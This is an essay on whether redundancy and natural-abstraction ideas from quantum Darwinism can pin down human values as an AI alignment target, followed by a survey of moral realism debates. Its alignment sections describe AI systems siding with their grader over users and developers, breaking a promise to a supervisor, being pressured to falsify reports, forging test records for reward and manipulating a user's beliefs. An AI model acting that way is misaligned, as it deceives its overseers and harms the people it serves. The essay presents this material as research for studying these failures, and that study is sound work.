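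The reply shows that a few shared dimensions needn't have simple content, but they could make people's judgements easier to predict. The essay estimates that if values have about ten dimensions, predictions of people's choices should improve little after about 150 comparisons. Researchers could run a similar test between societies by fitting a model to one society's judgements and using it to predict another's. If the model predicted which acts people condemned but not how they resolved conflicts between values, that would be good evidence that only the coarse content is shared.

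## Why a concept that is easy to find may still be an unsafe target

A con artist needs to know what his victims trust and hope for, and he uses that knowledge to rob them. An AI could likewise have a concept of kindness that matches its makers' in every case anyone has checked, and still pursue something else. Redundant records help explain how an AI comes to have a concept, but they don't determine what the AI does with it.

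### Redirecting a mind

In the comments on *The Plan − 2025 Update*, the reader who doubted that an AI would share concepts such as love made an exception for an AI built like a human mind. Another commenter replied that a humanlike design makes an AI more likely to have human value concepts but doesn't make it easier to direct the AI at them. The commenter thought good outcomes require being able to do that.

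Wentworth proposes directing the AI by retargeting its search. In the discussion of his original account, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he argued that capable problem-solvers split a problem into smaller ones and use the same search process on each. Such a process has to accept new goals, so an engineer would need to change only the top-level goal. As evidence that people have such a process, he listed what one colleague had done in about two years, including housing 13 people at two days' notice and getting books shipped abroad by Christmas.

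Critics replied that strong problem-solvers rely on shortcuts that suit only one goal. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has specialised rules for judging which moves are likely to win, along with a table of solved endgames. Neither would be much use if an engineer told it to keep as many pawns as possible instead. Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. Someone in a maze can estimate the distance to any exit by ignoring the walls. One critic accepted that the edit might work on a mind built as Wentworth described, but expected real systems to depend more on habits tuned to their training.

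The later dispute over *The Plan − 2025 Update* was partly about how long an edit would last. The critic who raised the island example thought that, after a century or more of research, scientists might be able to make a person work on a maths problem for ten minutes, since people already take up such problems without much reason. After that, the critic thought, the person would go back to acting on their own values. The critic also considered implanting a false memory that someone will reward a solution, but the person would believe it more or less only where a real reward was possible, and the edit would then be unnecessary.

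Work on emergent misalignment showed that small edits can change the general behaviour of current models. But suppressing a bad tendency is a smaller achievement than installing an exact goal that has to survive years of further learning. A successful edit must also target the right concept, and Wentworth himself warned that pointing a superintelligence at a slightly wrong target would be disastrous.

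### Good and apparently good

A slightly wrong target is easy to choose because natural concepts have other natural concepts close to them. For example, if "good" is a natural concept, "seems good but is bad" probably is too.

A bridge can be sound or unsound, and it can pass or fail its inspection. Cracks, sagging and vibration are records of whether it is sound, while certificates, insurers' files and newspaper reports are records of whether it passed. These two facts have four possible combinations, which can be sorted into two groups in seven ways. Anyone whose evidence reveals both facts can tell which group a bridge belongs to under all seven. Redundancy therefore gives no reason to choose "sound" over "passes inspection" as the target, and for many things people care about, appearances leave more records than the reality does.

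Examples can narrow the choice. If engineers train an AI only on sound bridges that passed and unsound bridges that failed, four of the seven concepts fit every example: "sound", "passes", "both", and "at least one of the two". Adding a sound bridge that failed and an unsound bridge that passed would leave only "sound". But to correctly label the unsound bridge that passed, the engineers need evidence the inspection missed.

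Even then, the AI may instead have learned "whatever the person labelling the examples will call good". More examples can't rule this out, because somebody has to label those too.

### Models that side with their grader

There is now good evidence that training can strengthen a rival of this kind. Many models learn by reinforcement, in which an automated grader scores their outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave identically to one whose goal is a high score whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

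Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of computer code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured

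R(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f),

where R is the rate at which the model uses style f. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

The experiment had to set two parties against each other because a simpler test had failed. In that test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that European law favoured a certain style. It adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership would want to comply, but its behaviour looked like obedience to the law.

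Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

They then tested something more serious than code style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish the job without the tool. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

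| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so the documents mainly showed that it would keep its word if it thought the grader cared. A second task, which pressured the model to falsify a report, gave a similar result.

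To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one code-style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. The method worked less well on a model they had trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

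The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The extra training on documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs, and the results don't describe the public version of o3, which had safety training. But they do show that a model can represent what its developers want and act on something else. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests anyway, and broke its promise.

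Højmark and colleagues describe the user, the grader and the developer as "natural abstractions" that any capable model has strong reason to represent. If they are right, a model can find all three concepts, and training still favoured the grader, which nobody wanted as a target. The grader isn't the only unwanted candidate, since Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible.

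### When the AI can write the records

Even an AI with the right concept may judge its success by records, and then it has a reason to change them. Recall the town where 1,000 residents tested a well with separate kits, giving a redundancy of 250. Suppose the town rewards an AI for clean results, and the AI can write 990 of the records. It writes "clean" on all of them, whatever the state of the water. Those records no longer carry any information about the well, so only ten still carry evidence. Four results are still enough to provide 90% of the available information, so the usable redundancy falls from 250 to

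10/4 = 2.5.

This assumes that everyone knows which ten are genuine. If they know only that all the forgeries read "clean", they have to count the records that read "contaminated", of which there will be about nine if the well is contaminated and about one if it isn't. An observer would have to read about 600 randomly chosen records to get 90% of the information, so there aren't enough records for even two observers working separately.

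A more careful forger would write "contaminated" on a tenth of its records to imitate ordinary errors. A contaminated well would then produce about 108 such records and a clean well about 100, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. All 1,000 records together would carry only about 0.12 bits. The forgeries also satisfy strong independence, because reading one doesn't help to predict another. Completeness fails, but nobody could discover this from the records, which look just like 1,000 honest tests of a clean well.

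The mathematics of natural latents doesn't prevent this. The state of the well was very nearly a natural latent over the two halves of the records, but only under the probabilities that held before the AI acted. The AI changes those probabilities when it forges records.

Redundancy makes cheating harder. A person who wanted to hide the contamination would have to bribe hundreds of residents, and might find it cheaper to clean the well. But if all the results pass through one database, an AI that can edit the database can change every copy at once. Records of what people want from AI have a related weakness. Developers often build them by asking people to compare a model's own answers, and *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that this lets the model influence the data that will train it.

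### Asking people can change what they want

In quantum Darwinism, observers can read scattered light without disturbing the object it came from. Observers can also read some records of human values without changing those values. Reading Ann's insurance policy doesn't change how she feels about her father's watch, but asking her about the watch might.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how people form preferences. People like a medical treatment better when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by the equivalent death rate. Their stated preferences also depend on the order of the questions and on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. After a difficult choice, they often come to value the chosen option more. Some researchers describe the effects of question order with non-commuting measurements, the mathematics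 that applies to vertical and horizontal spin, though this doesn't mean that minds are quantum systems. Because the answers can depend on which question comes first, two observers who ask different questions may not be reading copies of the same thing.

An AI can change people more by serving them than by asking them questions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effects lasted at least two months. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic information about the person it was addressing.

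Tomašev and colleagues model a person with values V and an assistant with a picture M of those values. At each step, the assistant moves its picture a fraction λ of the way towards the person's values, and its influence moves the person's values a fraction α of the way towards its picture. The person also learns from circumstances, moving a fraction w of the way towards the values that would suit those circumstances best. If the best values change by an amount v at each step, and we leave out random changes and the influence of neighbours, these rules give a steady gap between the best values and the person's of

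(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

Without the assistant, the gap would be v/w. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the assistant makes it five times as large, because it keeps pulling the person back towards an outdated picture. With λ = 1, the assistant makes it only a fifth larger. Tomašev and colleagues also describe "trust traps", in which the person keeps relying on the assistant because the two agree, even though both have fallen behind. The trap doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The model does assume that circumstances determine a best set of values, which a moral reformer might dispute.

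An AI may also have an incentive to change people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider an AI that maximises

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the AI's action, and R_θₜ is the score that the person gives the result in their state of mind θₜ at that moment. The AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. The first one costs 100 points by his present standards, but it turns him into a believer, and he then gives each later one 100 points. Over three or more steps, the AI does best by converting him. It hasn't forged anything, and every record of Bob's satisfaction is accurate.

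### Records that the AI can't rewrite

One reply to these problems is to choose targets whose records the AI cannot reach. In the well example, the town could lock away ten kits and reward the AI only for what they show. This could work well for physical conditions, as long as the protection covers everything between the fact and the record. If it covers only the kits, the AI could filter just the water that reaches them.

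Records made before the AI arrived are safer and avoid disturbance. A robot that learns people's wishes from the arrangement of their house uses records it had no chance to alter. But such records only describe the past. If an AI keeps serving the preferences people had at the start, it may hold them to views they would otherwise have outgrown, and even make them miserable by their own later standards. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

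Old records also don't determine how a concept applies to new cases. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that when people meet something unfamiliar enough, they revise their concepts in ways that depend on their values. An AI could learn today's concept of death perfectly from factual questions and still not know how people would apply it to a new case such as a mind stored on a computer.

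Protected records defend against forgery for targets such as clean water, but they don't defend against manipulation. A perfectly secure record of Bob's satisfaction would still show that he was delighted with his conspiracy theories.

### Aiming at a process for finding out

Another reply is to direct the AI at a process for finding out what people want instead of a list of values. Wentworth guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's own concepts than "human values". More ambitious proposals aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In one version, the AI works out what a group of people would conclude if they could reflect for as long as they needed, then acts on the answer.

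This has two advantages. To identify the process, the AI needs concepts such as "human being" and the laws of physics, which leave far more records than "kindness" does. And if the AI can predict the result without questioning anyone, it doesn't disturb the people whose values it is trying to learn.

But the answer would exist only as the AI's own calculation. There would be no separate copy to check it against, so it would fail the redundancy test even though the concepts that define it pass. It might also depend on details the makers had to choose, such as who takes part and how they first hear each question. The reader who raised doubts about love also doubted that an AI would learn such an idealised process as a simple concept, or that engineers could direct a search at it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that aiming at better-informed preferences leaves open how to help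 someone whose informed preferences change.

"User intention" is easier to check, because users can say when the AI has misunderstood them. But o3's later versions had a concept of the user and still favored the grader over the user. An AI can also influence what users intend.

Restrictions on the AI's influence might help. Kanwal and Tran suggest several, including one that allows only changes the person would still endorse at the end. Bob's case would pass this test because, as a believer, he endorses what happened to him, so ruling it out depends on their separate limits on manipulation and distorted beliefs. Carroll and colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which the AI may act only if every version of the person it could bring about would prefer the result to inaction. This protects Bob, but the AI may end up doing nothing in his case and several others. They compared eight objectives,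 including one based on idealised preferences, and found that each either risks influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be useful.

They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. But a friend's advice is usually one influence among many, and the person can compare it with what others say. When an assistant supplies most of what someone reads, they have fewer independent sources to check it against.

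## Whether agreement between observers makes a value objective

Even if everyone agreed that it is wrong to betray a friend, and an observer could confirm the agreement from any of a thousand separate sources, people could still ask whether it really is wrong. Physicists argue about a similar gap between agreement and objectivity in quantum Darwinism, and philosophers have proposed several ways to tell whether agreement about values reflects anything beyond the people who agree.

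### Buying several copies of the newspaper

Healey (2012), in *Observation and Quantum Objectivity*, argues that quantum Darwinism can explain why observers agree about a property whether or not the system has it. He compares the observers to Wittgenstein's character who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure what it says is true. Healey thinks the newspaper reader is better off than the observers, because the paper may at least be right. If the system has no such property, every record of it is misinformation.

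A serious worry is that observers may agree on a value that didn't exist before the first record of it formed. In the simulation by Ollivier and colleagues, a spin starts in an equal superposition of up and down, so on the usual understanding it is neither. After it has interacted with its environment, observers who read different fragments all find "up" or all find "down", and their results match what a direct measurement would then show.

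Several physicists accept, at least as a matter of wording, that agreement between observers (intersubjectivity) is distinct from objectivity. Le and Olaya-Castro concede that their definition may describe intersubjectivity rather than objectivity, but do not pursue the debate. *Emergence of noncontextuality under quantum Darwinism* (2021) keeps the word "objectivity" only because it is customary. *Thermodynamic Constraints on the Emergence of Intersubjectivity in Quantum Systems* (2025) renames the idea "ideal intersubjectivity" and extends it to measurements that destroy the system, after which observers can still agree about its initial state.

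Zurek (2022), in *Quantum Theory of the Classical*, gives the operational reply. He argues that people counted a state as real in classical physics because someone who knew nothing about it could find it out without disturbing it, and that pointer states pass the same test. Zurek calls consensus a practical criterion of objective existence, and he accepts that such existence arises as information about quantum states spreads and isn't intrinsic to them. He therefore gives up what Healey says is missing and argues that physics never needed it. *This elusive objective existence* objects that Zurek's account makes existence relative, and defends a single, absolute kind.

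The operational reply is fairly convincing for chairs, because someone who knows everything observers could find out about a chair's position has little left to ask. It is less convincing for values, because people who know exactly what a society approves of often still ask whether the society is right.

Healey's own repair rests on the view that a statement gets its content from the conclusions people can draw from it. "The electron went through the left slit" supports almost no conclusions if nothing in the apparatus could reveal the electron's path. A statement about a detector's reading supports many, because decoherence has spread the reading's effects through the surroundings. Such a statement can be true or false, and observers can check it in different parts of the environment. The drawback is that the property depends on the system's surroundings. That may be acceptable for values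 too, since a banknote's purchasing power also depends on its surroundings, and people can still be mistaken about it.

### Agreement without any link to the system

Observers can also agree perfectly about something unconnected with the system they think they are measuring. In *Witnessing the non-objectivity of an unknown quantum dynamics* (2022), Poderini, Rodari and colleagues call this "collective hallucination" and show how to detect it.

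Ann and Bob each hold one part of the environment and can choose between two measurements, each with the result +1 or −1. Their first measurements are supposed to reveal a property a of the system. Let x be the result of Ann's second measurement and y the result of Bob's. If both first measurements really do give a, one way of combining the results is

a·a + a·y − x·a + x·y = 1 + a(y − x) + xy.

If x and y are equal, the total is 2. If they differ, then xy is −1 and a(y − x) is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2. The average over many trials therefore can't exceed 2. But if Ann and Bob hold two entangled particles, the average can reach 2.5 while their first measurements still agree every time. Poderini and colleagues prove that at 2.5 the results are uncorrelated with anything else, including the system.

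The test used pairs of photons. The photons' polarisations served as Ann's and Bob's parts of the environment, and the system was a possible delay in the photons' timing. A crystal plate linked the delay to the polarisations. With a thick enough plate, the average stayed within the limit. Without a plate there was no link, yet the first measurements agreed about 98% of the time and the average reached 2.475. If quantum theory is correct, the results matched any candidate property of the system only about 51% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

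This shows that agreement between observers isn't enough to make a value objective. It doesn't refute Ollivier and colleagues' definition, because without the plate the environment held no information about the system and so failed their completeness condition. Poderini and colleagues also found that if Ann and Bob agree on both kinds of measurement, their results are always compatible with real properties of the system. Agreement on a wider range of questions is therefore better evidence of objectivity than repeated agreement on one.

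Kuang, Nagasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Measurement Objectivity*, ask whether a result reveals a property that was already there, which they treat as a separate question from both redundancy and agreement. Their test infers the system's earlier state from the result and checks whether that state would have given the same result with certainty. Suppose an experimenter prepares a spin as up nine times in ten and as down otherwise. A vertical measurement passes, because anyone who finds "up" can infer that the spin was up. A horizontal measurement fails, because the earlier state inferred from "left" would give "left" only 80% of the time.

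Passing the test shows that a result can be interpreted as revealing an existing property, given what the observer assumed beforehand, but it doesn't prove that the property existed. If the experimenter prepares up and down equally often, measurements in every direction pass, including measurements that don't commute with each other.

Ozawa (2019) showed in *Intersubjectivity and value reproducibility of outcomes of quantum measurements* that accurate measurements of the same observable agree, and concluded that they reproduce a value the observable already had. *Is Intersubjectivity Proven?* (2024) accepts this theorem but rejects the conclusion. *When will two agents agree on a quantum measurement outcome?* (2023) defends QBism, the view that quantum theory guides a single agent's expectations, and argues that the theory does not require two agents to agree.

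### Wimsatt and independent detection

A reader checking a news report learns more from a different newspaper than from a second copy of the same one, provided the two newspapers have different sources. Blume-Kohout and Zurek make this independence a condition of objectivity in *Quantum Darwinism*. They write that if many people learn about a property from one observer, that observer's opinion is objective, but the property itself may not be.

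In 1981, the philosopher William Wimsatt proposed, as a general test, that we regard something as real, or "robust", to the extent that we can detect it in several independent ways. Macbeth applies this test in Healey's example when he doubts the dagger he sees and tries to grasp it. Touching it is a better check than looking again, because whatever deceives his eyes may not deceive his hand. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin made a similar case for atoms by showing that more than a dozen methods, based on phenomena as different as radioactivity and the colour of the sky, gave roughly the same value for the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance.

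Suppose three methods are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together once in 1,000 trials. If half of each method's errors come from a fault they share, all three are wrong together about once in 20 trials, and adding a hundred more methods with the same fault barely lowers that rate. Wimsatt warned that robustness is often illusory for this reason.

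Wimsatt's test is stricter than counting copies. A million photons from a chair are a million records, but they are all of one kind. In *Quantum Darwinism*, Mason argues that a record is a correlation that survives noise, and that redundancy makes it survive, but a mistaken record can survive in the same way.

Heartbeat, breath and body heat pass Wimsatt's test as ways of telling whether an animal is alive. To judge whether an act is wrong, people use methods such as sympathy, reasoning and tradition. These sometimes disagree, which suggests they are somewhat independent, but they all operate through human minds with a common ancestry.

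### Williams on what explains convergence

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), asked why people agree rather than whether they do. He compared judgements of value with judgements of colour, which depend on human eyes. Other creatures see the same surfaces differently. But an explanation of how colour vision works also shows how it gives us reliable information about surfaces, and so justifies our judgements of colour.

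In ethics, Williams saw no hope that the truth of general claims about what is right would lead people to agree on them. He thought we might be able to explain how a society's moral concepts help its members find their way around it. But anyone who reflects on those concepts wants to know whether that society's way of life is a good one compared with others, and the explanation doesn't answer that.

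He was more optimistic about "thick" concepts such as cruelty and courage, which describe and evaluate at the same time. People who share such a concept largely agree, based on the facts, about when it applies. An outsider can learn to predict how they will use it without sharing their values. This is encouraging for anyone trying to find a concept like cruelty inside an AI, though finding it wouldn't make the AI care about cruelty.

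Redundancy makes Williams's question easier to investigate because we can trace where each person's judgement came from. If ten neighbours separately saw Alice kick her dog, what she did explains why they agree that she is cruel. But they didn't separately observe that cruelty is wrong. Most of them learned that from other people, and the records we would find are of people disapproving of cruelty.

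Williams thought the one intelligible route to a more objective ethics was to discover what kind of life is best for human beings, given their needs. Redundant records could help with this, since needs for sleep, safety and company leave evidence in every society. But Williams expected human nature to leave many options open. Every society restrains killing, injury and lying, he wrote, but the restraints take very different forms. Cross-cultural studies have since found much the same pattern.

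### Wright on how much a fact explains

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright proposed comparing kinds of fact by how many sorts of thing they help to explain other than people's beliefs about them. He called this the width of their cosmological role. For example, the wetness of rocks can explain why someone believes they are wet, but also why a small child who has touched them takes an interest in his hands, why a walker slips, and why lichen grows there. Wright doubted that moral facts have such a wide role, because any explanation they seem to provide works through people's moral beliefs.

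We might improve the redundancy test by striking out every record that exists only because somebody believed in the fact, and then counting the rest. A broken jaw would keep most of its records, including the X-ray, the swelling and the patient's trouble with eating. If the fact is instead that breaking the jaw was wrong, we would have to strike out the verdict, the apology and the newspaper's condemnation, and it isn't clear what would remain.

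Large social wrongs are the best candidates for moral facts with a wide role. Joshua Cohen argued in 1997 that the injustice of slavery helped end it, because slavery conflicted so deeply with the interests of enslaved people that they resisted it. They had reason to run away whether or not anyone had a theory of justice. A sceptic can reply that the suffering and the thwarted interests fully explain slavery's end, and that calling them unjust adds nothing to the explanation.

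The concept of what people value does much better on the redundant-records test than the concept of what is valuable. Ann's love for her father's watch explains why she winds it every night and insures it generously, and neither act depends on anyone, including Ann, having a belief about her love.

### Harman's burning cat

Gilbert Harman had already made a general version of the sceptic's reply in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He compared two observations. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else sees children set fire to a cat and thinks that what they are doing is wrong. Harman argued that we need to mention the proton to explain the physicist's thought, but that we can explain the second thought with only the children, the burning cat and the observer's upbringing, whether or not the act really was wrong.

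Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 by asking what would have happened if the moral facts had been different. If the children's act hadn't been wrong, they would have been doing something else, and the observer wouldn't have condemned it. If Hitler hadn't been morally depraved, he wouldn't have done what he did, and we wouldn't think him depraved. By this standard, moral facts do affect what we believe. Harman answered that a mere by-product could pass the same test. A falling barometer, for example, is a reliable sign of a storm but doesn't cause it.

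Neither philosopher used information theory, but it helps to separate what each got right. Let N be the natural facts about an act, W whether it is wrong, and X some record of the act. Most people on both sides accept that two acts can't differ in wrongness without differing in some other way, so N determines W. It follows that

H(W|X) ≤ H(N|X) and I(W;X|N) = 0.

The equation on the right expresses Harman's point that once we know the natural facts, learning that the act was wrong gives us no more information about the records. But this can't show that wrongness explains nothing, because the same equation holds for temperature once we know the position and velocity of every molecule. Temperature is still useful because it satisfies mediation, which means that once we know the temperature, observing one region of a gas gives us almost no more information about another.

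"Wrong" does badly by that standard, because if we know only that something wrong happened, a smell of petrol still makes it much more likely that we will find burnt fur. Character traits do better. Once we know that a man is dishonest, learning that he lied to his partner may tell us little more about whether he cheated on his taxes. Sturgeon's example of Hitler is also about character. Some moral concepts may therefore be useful summaries of what people do, which would give an AI a reason to learn them.

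The inequality on the left holds for any rule that sorts acts into two groups, so it helps the moral realist less than it first appears to. It implies that any record that reveals the natural facts also reveals whether an act was wrong, to a reader who knows which acts are wrong. But it implies the same about the rule of someone who thinks that burning cats is harmless fun. Redundant records can't show which rule is correct, so a detector of good and evil would need somebody to supply the rule first.

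### Boyd on goodness as a natural kind

In 1988, Richard Boyd tried to show how the world itself could supply the rule by arguing that goodness is a natural kind, much like a biological species. Tigers share a cluster of traits, none of them required, and mechanisms such as interbreeding hold the cluster together. Boyd suggested that things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation, health and control over one's own life, also form a cluster. They tend to support one another, with help from mutual respect and democratic institutions. On his account, "good" refers to this cluster because the cluster regulates how people use the word, just as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew chemistry.

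Redundancy can do more to test Boyd's proposal than the others. Suppose researchers had 40 measures of how well a community meets its members' needs. If Boyd is right, they should be able to estimate the community's overall condition from either half of the measures, and the two halves should be nearly independent once that condition is known. These are the two requirements for a natural latent. If friendship and health rose and fell separately, there would be no single cluster that "good" could refer to.

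Success would still leave a problem, because bad things cluster too. In a police state, informers, fear and propaganda support one another, and an observer could recognise the pattern from any small part of it. Boyd's account of meaning therefore has to explain why "good" names one cluster and not the other. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to that account with the example of a planet whose inhabitants use "good" much as we do, except that a different property regulates their use. Boyd's account implies that they and we would be talking about different things, but we would seem to most readers to be disagreeing.

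This example could become a practical problem with AI. If training ties an AI's use of "good" to whatever a grader rewards, then on Boyd's account the AI might be saying something true when it calls a falsified report good.

### When selection is the common source

Natural selection could explain why people agree about values without implying that they are right. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, introduce evolutionary debunking arguments with an example they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In these arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. Ancestors who loved their children and repaid favours left more descendants,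 whether or not these things are right.

This is like the town in which everyone copied a single test of the well. If what selection favoured had no connection with what is right, then our moral beliefs carry no information about what is right, however many people hold them. Unlike us, the town's residents could have bought a second kit and tested again.

A common reply is that the argument would also undermine trust in our eyesight, since selection shaped that too. But we can't explain why selection favoured good eyesight without mentioning real cliffs and predators, so the explanation supports our trust in our eyes, whereas we can explain why it favoured parental love without mentioning that parental love is right. David Enoch developed another reply, that survival is at least somewhat good, so a process that favours survival will tend to produce roughly correct beliefs. This would work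 if we could assume that survival is good, but that is one of the beliefs in question.

Sharon Street, who gave one of the best-known versions of the argument, concluded that moral facts depend on our attitudes. Selection would then have shaped both the facts and our beliefs about them, so the two would agree. Dale and Saad think this view is more vulnerable to the argument than it looks, because evolution may have influenced the belief that morality depends on attitudes. And if the view allows for moral mistakes, as most versions do, evidence about evolution may still count against particular values.

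More modest versions of the argument apply only to some values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone, which selection was unlikely to favour. Other versions apply to the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species. If these versions are sound, counting records could be misleading. Loyalty to one's own group has left records almost everywhere, but selection easily explains it. Concern for distant strangers has left far fewer records and is harder to explain by selection.

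The strongest versions conclude that all our values are deeply mistaken. The pill example doesn't support that conclusion, because learning about the pill doesn't show that the belief is false. Dale and Saad argue that even an unsound argument can lower people's confidence in their values, or change the values of an AI that encounters it. They don't claim that any of these arguments succeeds.

### Facts about what people value

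No number of records can make a fact a reason to act, as the records of slaves' legal status showed. David Hume observed in 1740 that writers on morality pass from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. That step would still need explaining even if physicists settled every question about quantum objectivity.

One answer is that alignment doesn't need to close this gap. Dale and Saad distinguish normative targets, such as doing what is right, from psychological targets, such as doing what people want. An AI with a psychological target needs only facts about people, and those facts do fairly well on Wright's test. Its makers, who already want to help, supply the reason to act.

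This is a good answer for many uses of AI. Dale and Saad write that there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only that user. They don't think this is enough for systems that could shape the future of humanity. Such a system would affect people who want incompatible things, so somebody would have to decide whose wishes count and how much, and they couldn't work that out from records of what people want.

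If the makers rely on redundancy to decide, they will favour majorities. Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 residents value quiet Sundays, and 20 have a religious objection to autopsies. An observer who questions residents at random needs to question only three for a 90% chance of finding someone who values quiet Sundays, so the town has enough residents for about 330 separate observers. An observer needs to question about 110 for the same chance of finding someone who objects to autopsies, so the town has enough residents for only nine. Yet the objection may matter far more to those who hold it than quiet Sundays matter to anyone. An observer who visited the minority's place of worship would find plenty of evidence, but would first have to know it was worth visiting.

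Power also affects who leaves records. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, so archives contain many records of what slaveholders wanted, but most enslaved people's wishes were never written down. Young children and animals leave no written records, and future generations have left no records of any kind.

Under this answer, an AI could also help people to do wrong. Dale and Saad point out that some people are sadists and that humanity's moral record is poor, so an AI that faithfully served human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. An AI that correctly understood and served what most of the free population of Virginia wanted in 1850 would have helped to catch people escaping slavery.

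People may also want others to correct them. If someone wants to be free of prejudice, an AI that serves that wish should consider evidence of prejudice, including evidence about where a belief came from. This helps only with errors that people would acknowledge if shown the evidence.

An AI that is free to correct people's values may also revise its own. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent a capable AI from discovering debunking arguments, because the premises appear in so many places in its training data. They recommend that AIs err on the side of changing too little, since failing to respond to a good argument is usually easier to put right than acting on a bad one.

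To make this more likely, they propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. An argument that misled one member might not mislead the others. The members would have to reach their views independently, and Dale and Saad warn that letting them debate could lead to groupthink. Their example uses three copies of GPT-4, each fine-tuned to defend a different moral theory. But Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. This suggests that three copies of one model would be far from independent, so their unanimous vote might be little better evidence than a single copy's vote.
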